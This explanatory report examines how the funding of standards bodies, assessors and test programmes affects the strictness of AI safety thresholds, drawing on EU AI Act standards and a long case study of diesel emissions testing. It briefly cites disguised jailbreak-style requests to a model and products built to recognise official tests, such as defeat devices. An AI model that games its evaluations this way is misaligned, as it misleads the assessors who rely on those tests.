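# Who pays for AI safety standards, and how funding affects the strictness of evaluation thresholds

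## What are standards, thresholds and conformity assessment, and who can pay for them?

AI safety standards are technical documents in which a group of experts has agreed what an AI system, or the organisation behind it, must do, or how to test it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a Geneva-based federation of national standards bodies, had more than 25,700 standards and related documents in its catalogue, according to *Shaping the future through standards*, its review of 2024. AI standards are recent additions, and none began to carry legal weight in Europe until 2026.

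Companies, governments, charitable foundations and buyers of standards all help pay for writing standards and checking products against them. People already ask whether the source of the money affects how strict the rules are for vehicle emissions and medical devices, and the same question now arises for AI. Strictness means how much a product must achieve to pass. It depends on the written limit, the test procedure and the verdict of whoever judges the result, and any of these can change without the others changing.

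### From an aim to a verdict

A presentation by ECOS (2026), a coalition of environmental groups that follows standards work, describes how European product law divides responsibilities. Policy sets the objectives, the law defines mandatory essential requirements without prescribing how to meet them, and voluntary standards supply the methods. A company's own policy can take the place of the law. For example, an AI developer may promise not to release a model with some dangerous ability, and must then decide how it would detect that ability.

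A technical working group, which is a committee of experts, then drafts the standard. According to Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux* (2026), its members come from companies, represent countries or act as individuals, and they negotiate everything in the document, including its scope and key definitions. If the standard concerns performance, they also need a test that produces a number, and a threshold, the value or condition that separates a pass from a fail. In AI, crossing a threshold may instead trigger a safeguard, such as tighter security around a model that scores above a certain mark on a test of hacking skill.

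Conformity assessment is the check that a product, system or organisation meets a standard or a legal requirement. Either the maker or an outside body may carry it out. When EU law requires an outside assessor, it is usually a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

Some standards contain no numerical pass mark. One example is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced as the first published standard supporting the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It covers quality management, meaning the system of procedures that an AI provider has to define, put in place and maintain. Such requirements are descriptive, so an assessor must judge whether a firm's documents and practices match them. One assessor may accept sparse documentation that another would reject under the same wording.

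### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a law requires AI models to refuse dangerous requests. A working group writes a standard that tests a model once on each of 1,000 such requests and allows a failure rate of at most 2%. If the model gives harmful help in 15 cases, its failure rate is 1.5%, so the assessor certifies that it meets the standard.

If the working group had set the limit at 1%, the model would have failed with the same 15 answers. A change like this is easy to notice because anyone can read the limit in the text.

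The test set can have as large an effect with much less publicity. Keep the limit at 2%, but replace 200 of the plain requests with disguised ones, such as a request for a poison recipe presented as a scene in a novel. If the model helps with 10% of the disguised requests and still with 1.5% of the plain ones, it fails 20 times plus 12 times, or 3.2% overall. Repetition matters even more. Real users can ask again, so a stricter procedure might put each request to the model ten times and count a failure if any of the ten answers helps. With an independent 1.5% chance of harm in every answer, the failure rate would be 1 − 0.985¹⁰, about 14%. (In practice the failures would probably cluster on the same requests, and the rise would be smaller.)

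Whether the model passes also depends on how the standard treats statistical uncertainty. Fifteen failures in 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of 1.5%, but with the customary 95% margin, the true rate on requests of this kind could be anywhere from just under 1% to about 2.5%. The model passes if the standard applies the 2% limit to the estimate, but fails if the limit applies to the top of the margin, since passing would then require 11 failures or fewer.

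The assessor's judgement can also change the result. Suppose a different model helps with 24 of the 1,000 requests, a rate of 2.4%, and its developer objects that six of them were harmless questions that don't belong in the test set. If the assessor agrees and removes them, the rate falls to 18 in 994, or 1.8%, and the model passes; otherwise it fails. Because the objection may be sound, an outsider would find it hard to tell leniency from good judgement.

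Even the aim of a test can change. If the government issues guidance that "dangerous" covers weapons but not hacking, hacking requests drop out of the test set, and a model that handled them poorly may pass without having improved.

### The legal effect of a harmonised standard

Many standards matter only because customers ask for them, but a harmonised standard has legal effect. It is a European standard that the European Commission has requested from one of three recognised bodies: CEN, CENELEC (the two work together as CEN-CENELEC) and ETSI. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it are legally presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission's guidance on AI standards, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove compliance if they doubt it. A firm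 can ignore the standard, but it then has to show for itself that its product complies.

The process for AI began in May 2023, when the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These standards cover systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models instead have a code of practice, which is also voluntary but carries no presumption of conformity. Commission officials attend the European AI standards committee's meetings but don't draft anything. Hennessy and Mügge report that consultants usually evaluate the finished text before the Commission decides whether to cite it.

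EN 18286 has been through the whole sequence. According to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert, it entered into force as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The high-risk duties start later, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the rules now apply from December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and from August 2028 for high-risk systems inside regulated products.

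If a cited standard contained the 2% limit from the invented case, a developer at 1.5% would be presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that thought 2% too loose would have to show that the model still broke it. Legislators would have voted only for a duty to refuse dangerous requests, so for most practical purposes the working group would have decided how much danger the law allows. A real version of this problem arises in standards on AI bias, which lead to the question of how much residual bias is acceptable. Hennessy and Mügge regard this as an ethical matter beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies.

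The Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard, but the committee drafts it, and who sits on the committee depends partly on who can afford to. A Commission evaluation from June 2025 drew attention to the limited range of stakeholders taking part in standards work, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Meanwhile, judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the legal status of standards.

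### The ways of paying

Much of the cost of a standard never appears in a standards body's accounts. In a self-financed working group, which has no central budget, participants or their employers pay for time and travel. BSI, the British national standards body, reported 12,643 committee members on 1,564 committees in its annual report for 2025. If each gave ten days a year (an illustrative guess, not BSI's figure), the total would exceed 126,000 working days. Orgalim, a federation of European technology manufacturers, wants tax incentives for companies that take part in standards work and funding for small and medium-sized ones. University departments and consumer groups have the same costs but no product sales to offset them.

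Membership dues pay for the secretariat that organises this work. At ETSI, a company's dues and voting weight both rise with its turnover in electronic communications. In 2025 the full flat fee was €3,150 for a micro-enterprise and €2,100 for a university. A small organisation can easily spend more on an expert's salary than on dues.

Standards bodies also sell the standards that committees write. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, lists the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80. A provider that wants the presumption of conformity therefore has to buy the standard before it can start applying it.

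Firms mostly pay for their own outside conformity assessments. In a client-pays assessment, the firm both chooses and pays its assessor. A single organisation may earn money both from writing standards and from assessing firms against them. BSI reported publishing 2,813 standards in 2025. In the same report, it counted 20,517 clients certified to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and 3,351 certificates under the EU's medical device rules. Its revenue from all activities was £748.9 million.

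Governments fund this work either through grants or through agencies that do it with their own staff, such as a government laboratory that tests AI models. The European Commission has given CEN-CENELEC several grants for the AI Act standards. Such grants can pay for secretariat support, or for hired experts where a committee lacks technical knowledge or a sufficient range of participants. A separate EU-backed programme, StandICT, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts for work in international standards bodies. That averages about €8,000 each, which helps with travel and time but is too little to serve as a salary.

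Philanthropy is the remaining source of funding. A foundation can fund researchers to build a test set, or pay for a civil society group to sit on a committee. It has no product under evaluation, though it may well have firm views about which dangers should be tested for.

These sources feed different links in the chain. Employers pay for most of the drafting, while assessed firms pay for most of the outside verdicts. The accounts of a standards body show mainly what lies between, the cost of running the system and publishing its output. ISO's income for 2024 gives an idea of the proportions:

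| Source of ISO's income, 2024 | Thousand Swiss francs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Membership fees | 22,646 | 45% |
| Royalties from members that sell ISO standards | 14,936 | 30% |
| ISO's own net sales | 7,028 | 14% |
| Funds for capacity-building and ISO's strategy | 5,263 | 11% |
| Total | 49,873 | 100% |

Royalties and sales together bring in 44% of ISO's total income, almost as much as membership. They matter even more for ordinary operations, which cost ISO 44.6 million francs that year. Membership dues covered about half of that cost, and royalties and sales covered the rest, leaving a surplus of only 40,000 francs. ISO's income includes no fees from assessed firms because ISO does not certify anyone. ETSI, which lets anyone download its standards for free, relies far more on its members. Their contributions came to €19.5 million in 2024, or 71.9% of income according to ETSI.

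Income from sales is now under pressure in Europe because of the legal effect of harmonised standards. People can reasonably object to paying to read a document if following it is the surest way to comply with the law. EPRS reports that recent case law requires free access to the content of harmonised standards. At a European Economic and Social Committee hearing in March 2026, Guillaume Roty, head of the Commission's standards policy unit, said the court's position was that standards should be public, free and accessible, according to the published highlights (EESC, 2026). The problem also affects ISO, because European bodies can adopt its standards in full. Orgalim accepts that access needs a solution but asks for one that is financially viable. If income from sales shrinks, the standards bodies will have to cut their costs or find the money elsewhere, most likely from member companies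 and the public budget.

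## How could the source of money change how strict a threshold is?

A payer can change how strict a threshold is without bribing anyone. Money affects who comes to the committee's meetings, whose measurements the committee works from and, once the standard exists, which assessor gets the contract. Any of these can make the written limit, the test or the verdict stricter or more lenient.

### Who attends, and whose data they use

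Taking part in standards work is expensive. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites a 2002 estimate that a medium to large company spends $50,000 a year on each standards body it joins, counting salaries, travel and fees. Hewlett Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 of them in 2003.

Firms pay because they have a lot at stake in particular decisions, while the people on the other side usually have only a little each. Suppose a stricter limit would be worth $2 to each of 10 million customers and would cost each of four manufacturers $3 million. The limit would be worth having, since customers would gain $20 million and manufacturers would lose $12 million. But every manufacturer would spend $50,000 to save $3 million, while no customer would spend that much to gain $2. Farrell and Simcoe describe this as a free-rider problem,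 which encourages over-representation of firms with a vested interest in a particular solution.

Some bodies try to correct for unequal funding. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers in the United States, does not let any single category of interest hold a majority on a committee. This rule limits each category's share of the votes, but it doesn't give a consumer group the staff to draft text or attend every call.

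Money also pays for measurements. A committee that wants to set a limit needs to know at what level harm begins, and sometimes only the firms that make or use the product have measured it. For example, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private, not-for-profit association of workplace-health professionals (*Public Affairs and Communication Policy*, 2022), publishes Threshold Limit Values, which hygienists use to decide how much of a chemical workers can safely be exposed to. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, found that unpublished corporate communications were important in setting the values for 104 substances. For 15 of these, the documentation relied entirely on such communications. They tried to obtain written copies and mostly failed. A follow-up article, *ACGIH: Low Threshold of Credibility* (1994), criticizes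 ACGIH for omitting all citations to these communications from its newest documentation.

An honest committee can set too lenient a limit if a manufacturer withholds data. Suppose the manufacturer has measured the lowest harmful exposure at four plants and got 20, 35, 50 and 80 units, but sends the committee only the 50 and the 80. If the committee sets limits at a tenth of the lowest harmful level, it will choose 5 units instead of 2, and a workplace with an exposure of 4 will pass.

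Castleman and Ziem's count shows that the committee depended on companies for information, but showing that the limits were too loose requires the history of particular substances. Egilman and Reinert argue in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value* that the asbestos guideline was already clearly inadequate when it was first proposed. They blame scientific indifference as well as corporate influence, and only corporate influence is related to money.

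### Holding out

Consensus rules can give a well-funded participant more power than its single vote suggests. ISO's directives define consensus as general agreement with "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Unanimity isn't required, and two-thirds of the participating members can approve a draft international standard. But the committee must make every attempt to resolve negative votes, so a firm with a salaried expert and plenty of time can delay a standard for a long while without a veto.

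Farrell and Simcoe model standard setting by committee as a war of attrition. Two firms each sponsor a proposal, and each knows only the quality of its own. They cannot compromise or pay each other to give way, so the committee waits until one concedes. Both firms would rather have either proposal than no standard, but the winner benefits more. A firm with a good proposal has more to gain from holding out, so the firm with the weaker proposal concedes first and the committee adopts the better one.

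The drawback is delay, which grows with vested interest (the winner's share minus the loser's, divided by the loser's). As an invented example, suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the losing proposal has a quality of 0.5, and both firms discount the future at 10% a year. By their formula, if the winner gets twice as much as the loser, the wait lasts about 2.9 years and the standard loses a quarter of its value. If the winner gets four times as much, the wait lasts about 8.6 years and the standard loses 58% of its value.

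A neutral member who doesn't know which proposal is better can still help by waiting a while and then choosing one at random. When the winner gets twice as much, the neutral member would step in after about 14 months. By then, any firm with a proposal in the bottom third has already conceded, and waiting longer would do more harm than good.

The model is about compatibility standards, where everyone wants some agreement. With a safety limit, a firm that would have to redesign its product may prefer no limit at all, so it benefits from delay. A consumer group that wants a 1% failure limit may then accept 2% this year rather than argue for 1% over the next four years, which loosens the limit without the firm outvoting anyone.

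Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured how long such fights last at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards used to run the internet. In his model, members must all agree, and they can improve their proposals over time and offer one another concessions. Some delay is worthwhile because it gives the technology time to improve. Delay becomes excessive when members care whose proposal wins and a concession hurts the giver more than it helps the receiver.

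His data cover 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003, when the IETF changed from a quasi-academic group into one where companies fought over commercial interests. For each committee he calculated a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on its mailing list that belonged to the private sector. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days to the development of a standard, with variants of the comparison giving between 5.4 and 12.3 days. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 points, which implies roughly eight extra months for a process that took 774 days on average.

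Simcoe measured how long standards took, and a slower standard isn't necessarily looser. In his model, conflict raises the quality a proposal needs to win. He adds that the gain could be small if members reach agreement by fitting everyone's demands into the design.

### Choosing a friendly standards body

A firm that expects trouble from one standards body can sometimes take its proposal to another. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes the limits of this strategy. In the model, users can see how attractive a proposal looks but not its quality. The proposal's sponsor chooses a certifier, such as a standards body, and certifiers differ in how much they care about the sponsor's profit compared with users' benefit. The certifier learns the proposal's quality and decides whether to endorse it. Users know how much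 the certifier favors sponsors, and they adopt the proposal only if the endorsement leads them to expect a benefit.

A tough certifier is more likely to refuse a proposal, but users trust its approval more. The sponsor therefore picks the friendliest certifier that users will still believe. If the proposal is obviously attractive, the sponsor can choose a very friendly certifier and offer users few concessions. A sponsor with a weak proposal has to use a tougher certifier and make more concessions, such as cheap patent licences.

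Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, compared this prediction with the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in computing, electronics and telecommunications. They scored each body from 0 to 4 for friendliness to sponsors, giving a point, for example, if all its members were corporations. A second score, from 0 to 2, counted the concessions the body required on patent licensing and disputes. The correlation between the two scores was −0.53, so bodies friendlier to sponsors tended to require fewer concessions. Chiao and colleagues caution that the result is better read as correlation than causation if sponsors lack a wide choice of bodies. The result also concerns patents, so it applies to safety only by analogy.

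Under this theory users punish leniency, but they can do so only if they recognise a lenient body, and they have reason to only if they suffer the consequences of a bad product themselves. With safety standards, often neither condition holds, and a buyer may not care much if the harm falls on somebody else. Legal privileges further weaken the pressure from users, because a firm gets the same presumption of conformity whether the harmonised standard it follows is lenient or demanding. Firms have little room to shop for a lenient body at the drafting stage, because only three bodies can write harmonised standards under EU law, but they have more room when they choose an assessor.

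### Honest assessors with different pass marks

Suppose a standard requires "adequate" protection, and each assessor has an honest opinion about what score out of 100 is adequate. The opinions are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100. A firm that is assigned an assessor faces an average pass mark of 50. If the firm can instead choose among n assessors and knows their pass marks, it will choose the one with the lowest.

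The average of that lowest mark is 100/(n + 1). If n points are placed at random on a line from 0 to 100, they cut it into n + 1 pieces. By symmetry, the pieces all have the same average length, 100/(n + 1), and the lowest mark is at the end of the first piece.

| Assessors to choose from | Average of the lowest pass mark | Chance that a product scoring 30 passes somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30% |
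| 3 | 25 | 66% |
| 5 | 17 | 83% |
| 10 | 9 | 97% |

Strictness falls in this example only because the firm chooses which assessor's opinion is used. Nobody is corrupt, no assessor has changed its mind, and the average opinion in the profession is still 50.

The example exaggerates the spread of marks, however, because assessors work from the same text and often have similar training. If their marks lay between 45 and 55, the lowest of ten would average 45.9, and shopping would gain the firm about 4 points instead of 41. A precisely worded standard therefore limits what a firm can gain by choosing its assessor, while a descriptive one such as EN 18286 leaves more room for honest disagreement. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp make a similar argument about credit ratings. They consider rating agencies whose forecasts are all unbiased, and argue that shopping for ratings became worthwhile because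 the assets grew more complex.

Real firms also have to find out which assessors are lenient, and a second assessment takes time and money. A regulator may bar an assessor whose pass mark is absurdly low. Buyers may learn to distrust that assessor's certificates, as in Lerner and Tirole's model.

Much also depends on whether outsiders hear about failed attempts. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, point out that certifiers may keep rejections secret because applicants want to avoid the stigma. In their model, forcing certifiers to publish rejections benefits sellers and leaves buyers less informed about quality, because of how sellers then choose among tiers of certification. The simple example ignores that choice.

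### The hope of repeat business

The pass marks in the example stay fixed, but in practice an assessor will notice when clients go elsewhere. Suppose it earns $40,000 a year from a client and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. Failing a borderline product puts $400,000 at risk, while passing it harms the assessor only if something goes wrong later and somebody traces the problem back to the verdict. The assessor may become lenient without deciding to, by finding the client's explanations a little more convincing, for instance when the client asks it to remove six disputed questions from a test of 1,000.

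*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the AI companies they evaluate, and notes that the bias may be unconscious. It suggests that insurers could be better payers because they have a financial interest in measuring risk accurately. Yet it declines to recommend any payment model, since there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. (A field experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, is one of the few direct tests.)

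Shopping and repeat business need different remedies. A regulator could end shopping by assigning the first assessor at random. But if the client could then decide whether to renew the contract, the assessor would still have a reason to please the client.

### When the government pays

A publicly funded agency doesn't depend on the companies whose products it tests for money, but it needs the ministry's support for next year's budget. If the minister wants a national industry to grow, the agency's staff may expect a strict limit to cause trouble and choose an easier test before anybody asks them to. Companies can also influence a public body through the government. Chiao and colleagues write that standards bodies with only governmental members might be prone to pressure from national corporations.

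Political pressure can equally make thresholds stricter. After a scandal, a minister may want to look tough. The public is also more likely to blame an agency for approving a product that kills people than for keeping a useful one off the market, because the people who would have benefited seldom know it.

A budget can affect how strict a threshold is even if the funder applies no pressure. Suppose a dangerous fault appears once in every 5,000 trials. An agency that can afford 10,000 trials has an 86% chance of seeing it at least once, while an agency that can afford 1,000 has an 18% chance. Both may apply the same written limit, but far more faulty products will pass the cheaper test. Foundations also affect strictness when they choose which dangers to fund tests for, since a danger without a test has no threshold in practice.

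### Why firms may want strict standards

Firms can have good reasons to pay for strict rules, such as raising their rivals' costs, although industry money has so far mostly seemed to make rules more lenient. If a standard requires a test that costs $1 million per product, a company that sells a million units pays $1 per unit, while a company that sells 10,000 pays $100. The large company may happily vote for the test. Farrell and Simcoe cite a press report on firms that used obscure standards bodies to "cripple new technologies and hog-tie rivals".

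Firms in the same market also share a reputation. If one brand of e-bike battery catches fire, customers may become wary of all of them, and careful makers lose sales too. Liability can also give firms a reason to want strict standards, because having met a strict standard is a better defense in court than having met a weak one. And Lerner and Tirole's model implies that a company whose product people distrust may need a tough certifier, because people wouldn't believe a lenient one.

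Industry's knowledge is probably the strongest argument for involving it in setting standards. A company's engineers know how its products fail and which tests a designer can pass without making the product any safer. Without such people, a committee may set a limit that looks strict but relies on a test that detects no real problems. Even for Castleman and Ziem's 15 substances, there might have been no limits at all without the companies' information.

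I would expect these motives to produce strict rules, but not evenly strict ones.

A firm that uses a standard against its rivals will ask for strict requirements where it already complies, but this motive gives it no reason to support a limit that would force it to redesign its own product. Industry funding may therefore make a standard stricter where compliance costs the funders little and more lenient where it costs them a lot, with little change in average strictness. Concerns about reputation and liability give firms a broader reason to support strict limits, though these concerns matter most when people can see the harm and trace it to a product.

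### Separating money from expertise

If a study found that committees with more industry funding set looser limits, the funding might be the cause, but there are other possible explanations. Industry experts may know that a tighter limit would be unachievable or would do no good. Companies also send people to committees on commercially important subjects, and the right limit for those subjects may be different.

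The comparison can also mislead in the opposite direction. If companies put the most money into committees where a strict limit threatens them, the committees with the most industry money may have the strictest limits, even though the money weakened every one of those limits.

Simcoe faced the same difficulty with delay, since committees full of company engineers might be slow because their technology is complicated. He therefore compared standards with the IETF's other publications, which include experimental ideas and advice on implementation. These go through the same process, often in the same committee, but carry no official endorsement, so firms have little reason to fight over them. If complexity were the cause, both kinds of document should have taken longer in the more commercial committees. The standards did, but the other documents showed little or no change. His figure of 7.8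 days is the difference between the two trends.

Strictness is harder to study because researchers need a standard of comparison that comes from neither the committee nor the assessor. The clearest evidence on written limits would come from comparing a committee whose funder changed, while its experts, subject and governing law stayed the same, with a similar committee whose funding did not change. Committee records could also help if they showed which limit each member proposed and what data the members had. A researcher could then give the same data to experts with no stake in the outcome and ask them to propose a limit. It would be hard to attribute a gap between the two groups' limits to differences in information, though the outside experts would need comparable technical skill.

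To test whether the source of money affects verdicts, a regulator could randomly assign similar products to assessors under two payment arrangements, then have a separate laboratory retest a sample without knowing who had paid. Greater expertise should reduce both wrongful passes and wrongful failures, while a wish to please the client should increase only wrongful passes. The retest would also have to resemble ordinary use, because a manufacturer can design its product to recognise the official test and get a false pass whoever pays the laboratory, as happened with vehicle emissions.

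## How did funding affect vehicle emissions limits and tests?

Between 2001 and 2015, the European Union cut its limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) from new diesel cars from 500 milligrams per kilometre to 80. NOx includes nitrogen dioxide, which damages health. Diesel cars kept passing the official test, but most of them emitted several times the limit on the road. Funding is an obvious possible explanation, because carmakers paid the people who tested their cars, and industry experts made up over half of the group that worked on a better test. But governments with national car industries to protect also influenced the rules.

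### How a car gets approved

A carmaker can't sell a new model in the EU without type approval, a certificate that the prototype meets safety, environmental and production requirements. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), national type-approval authorities grant the certificates and accredit technical services, which do the testing. An approval from one member state is valid in all the others.

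When the Volkswagen scandal broke in 2015, a carmaker could apply to any of 28 authorities for approval. It usually chose the technical service too, and paid it directly. The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that the authority could challenge that choice but seldom did. The technical service often only watched a test in the carmaker's own laboratory, which the carmaker could run many times beforehand. Some technical services also sold carmakers advice on emissions tests.

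Carmakers paid for their own assessments and had ample opportunity to shop around for a favourable assessor. Witnesses told the inquiry that authorities interpreted the common rules differently, and that a carmaker might choose an authority for its flexibility. They also gave more innocent reasons for the choice, such as language, location and speed. Outsiders could learn little from the number of rejections, because a manufacturer that expected to be rejected would stop the process first.

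There is less evidence that payment changed anyone's behaviour. UTAC, a French technical service, came closest to admitting that it did. The inquiry cites UTAC for the point that a technical service running extra tests on its own initiative would have to pay for them and might endanger its commercial relationships with carmakers. No national authority had ever asked for such tests. The Commission told the inquiry that it had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest. Authorities and technical services denied that their funding was a problem, but their denials are weak evidence because they benefited from the arrangement. Still, technical services rarely needed to be lenient about NOx, because the cars met the limit in the official test.

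### The laboratory and the road

That test was the New European Driving Cycle, a 20-minute programme on rollers that simulated 11 kilometres of driving at an average of 34 km/h. Carmakers knew the programme in advance and tuned their cars to it. Some cars cleaned their exhaust fully only near the temperatures used in the test, or only for about as long as the test lasted. Carmakers said the temperature settings protected the engine, a purpose the law allowed, but Parliament's inquiry found that the technology's limits rarely justified the settings.

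The auditors cite average road emissions of about 800 mg/km for diesel cars built to the Euro 5 standard, which had a limit of 180, and about 450 mg/km for Euro 6 cars, which had a limit of 80. Road emissions fell by 44% between the two standards, but the limit fell by 56%, so average emissions went from 4.4 to 5.6 times the limit. After the scandal, several governments retested cars and found some that emitted more than ten times the limit.

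Carbon dioxide emissions followed a similar pattern. Between 2001 and 2016, the average new car's official emissions fell by almost 31%, but the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, estimates that emissions on the road fell by only 9%.

Parliament's inquiry concluded that carmakers could have met the NOx limits on the road with technology already available, and that some chose not to for economic reasons. They could have made that choice whoever paid the tester, because cars could pass the test while exceeding the limits on the road. The EU kept that test mainly for political reasons. Officials had known since at least 2004–2005 that emissions were higher on the road than in the test, but their priority was to cut carcinogenic soot quickly. In 2007, legislators therefore adopted the Euro 5 and 6 limits with the old test and asked the Commission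 to keep it under review.

### Fifty thousand dollars' worth of driving

The road tests that exposed Volkswagen began as an attempt to show that diesel cars could be clean. The US limit on NOx, about 40 mg/km, was much stricter than Europe's, and Volkswagen's diesels regularly passed the American test. According to slides by CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University, the ICCT wanted to test American diesels to convince European legislators that low emissions were achievable. Fortune (2015) also reported that the ICCT had set out to prove that modern diesels were clean.

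The university team won the grant in 2012, according to MPR News' *How a little lab in West Virginia caught Volkswagen's big cheat* (2015). The team fitted portable measuring equipment to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). For the worse car, that means roughly 600 to 1,400 mg/km. The same cars had performed as the team expected in the California regulator's laboratory, team leader Daniel Carder said in Claims Journal's *West Virginia University That Exposed VW Emission Scheme Did it Before* (2015).

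*West Virginia Engineer Presented VW Emissions Findings a Year Ago* (Morgan, 2015) reports that the study cost $50,000. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that a medium to large company spent the same amount each year on a single standards body. The team delivered its final report to the ICCT in May 2014. In September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to the California regulator that they had used a defeat device, software that detected a laboratory test and turned the exhaust controls fully on only during the test. Volkswagen then acknowledged installing it in 11 million cars worldwide, and its criminal fine in the United States alone was $2.8 billion.

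The ICCT had no contract with a carmaker to lose, which helped. A technical service with UTAC's worries would probably not have tried the same thing. But public money had already paid for similar measurements in Europe. The Commission's Joint Research Centre began road tests in 2007 and found that diesel cars averaged two to four times the NOx limit, with peaks of up to 14 times. Commission officials called one car's results "a clear case of hard cycle beating". Neither the Commission nor any national authority then looked for defeat devices, so the main difference in the United States was that regulators followed up the results.

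Independent funding also did not stop Volkswagen from cheating on US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) emissions tests for seven years. The EPA collects fees from carmakers but hands them to the Treasury, and Congress decides how much the agency can spend.

### A limit of 80 that allowed 168

In January 2011, the Commission set up a working group to design a test of "real driving emissions". The group was open to anyone, but participants needed the time and expertise to attend a large number of meetings. Parliament's inquiry found that over half of the participants came from carmakers and other automotive companies. At three meetings in 2016, there were between 43 and 47 people in the room:

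| Participants | Number at each meeting |
|---|---|
| Carmakers | 21–23 |
| Other automotive companies | 9–12 |
| Member states | 5–7 |
| Technical services | 1–5 |
| Research institutes, civil society and NGOs | 1–2 |

These meetings took place after the main decisions on NOx, so they only suggest who attended earlier ones. Witnesses said the imbalance arose because campaign groups lacked the resources to attend and the Commission lacked technical experts of its own. Most member states didn't take part either, although they had public funds to pay for it.

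The inquiry accused industry representatives of constantly delaying the work by reopening settled questions. The group had planned to finish drafting by September 2013 but did not complete the first part of the rules until November 2014. Some of this delay was probably unavoidable. Early portable equipment for testing cars was inaccurate, and several witnesses blamed slow EU decision-making rather than political interference. The inquiry accepted that these problems were real but found that they did not fully explain the delay, which it also attributed to lobbying and political priorities.

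Portable equipment is less accurate than laboratory equipment, so regulators multiply the legal limit by a "conformity factor" to set the highest result they will accept on the road. With a limit of 80 mg/km and a factor of 2.1, a diesel car can emit up to 168 mg/km (80 × 2.1) and pass.

Measurement error can justify only part of that allowance. The inquiry put the maximum additional uncertainty of the portable equipment at about 30%, which would justify a factor of 1.3 and a limit of 104 mg/km. The remaining 64 mg/km of the allowance gave carmakers time to adapt. Even the Commission's proposed factor of 1.6, or 128 mg/km, was 24 mg/km higher than measurement error could justify.

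The Commission presented its proposal to a committee of national government representatives on 28 October 2015, less than six weeks after the Volkswagen scandal broke. It wanted a factor of 1.6 at first and 1.2 later. The European Commission's *Final minutes of the 51st meeting of the Technical Committee* (2015) record what individual governments asked for instead. The table converts their factors into limits for diesel cars.

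| Position | First-step factor | Limit on the road (mg/km) | Second-step factor | Limit on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.4 | 112 | 1.18 | 94 |
| Commission proposal | 1.6 | 128 | 1.2 | 96 |
| United Kingdom | 2.2 | 176 | – | – |
| Spain | 2.3 | 184 | 1.6 | 128 |
| Sweden | 2.5 | 200 | 1.2 | 96 |
| Italy | 2.5 | 200 | 1.4 | 112 |
| Czech Republic | 2.7 | 216 | 1.7 | 136 |
| Romania | 2.8 | 224 | 1.8 | 144 |
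| Bulgaria | 3 | 240 | – | – |
| **Adopted** | **2.1** | **168** | **1.5** | **120** |

Italy preferred a factor of about 3 but would accept 2.5. Germany wanted a higher factor than the Commission's but gave no number. Ireland, Malta, Cyprus and Portugal supported the Commission.

The chairman then suggested 2.1 and 1.5, but most governments found this too strict, so it failed to win a majority. The Commission's next proposal, which passed, kept the same numbers but made some concessions. For example, carmakers' descriptions of their emission controls would be confidential, and the second step became a factor of 1.0 plus a "measurement tolerance" of 0.5, subject to annual review.

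The new test was still a large improvement. In its press release about the vote, the European Commission (2015) said the gap between road and laboratory emissions averaged 400%, which would mean about 400 mg/km on the road for a car that just met the limit of 80. By November 2018, 463 diesel models had passed the road test at 168 mg/km or less, according to the German automobile club ADAC. The auditors concluded that the test had cut emissions significantly, but that a limit of 128 mg/km could have cut them further. For a car that emits exactly the limit and covers 15,000 km a year, the lower limit would mean 0.6 kg less NOx a year.

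The strictness of the test also depends on more than the factor. The road test doesn't cover temperatures below −7 °C or aggressive driving, so a carmaker could still design a car that pollutes heavily in those conditions. Since 2018, the rules have also allowed testers to adjust a result downwards if the car's carbon dioxide emissions suggest that the trip was unusually demanding.

Three EU capitals challenged the conformity factors in the EU's General Court, which annulled them in December 2018. According to a Commission statement carried by Wired-Gov, the court found that the Commission had exceeded its powers by setting the factors through a committee instead of ordinary legislation. The court didn't question the technical need for such factors. The Commission appealed, as the campaign group Transport & Environment reported, and also asked legislators to restore the factor of 2.1 and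 a second-step factor that it had already lowered to 1.43 (114 mg/km). In January 2022, the EU's Court of Justice overturned the 2018 judgment because the cities had no standing to bring the case, so neither court decided whether 2.1 was too lenient.

### The attempt to end direct payment

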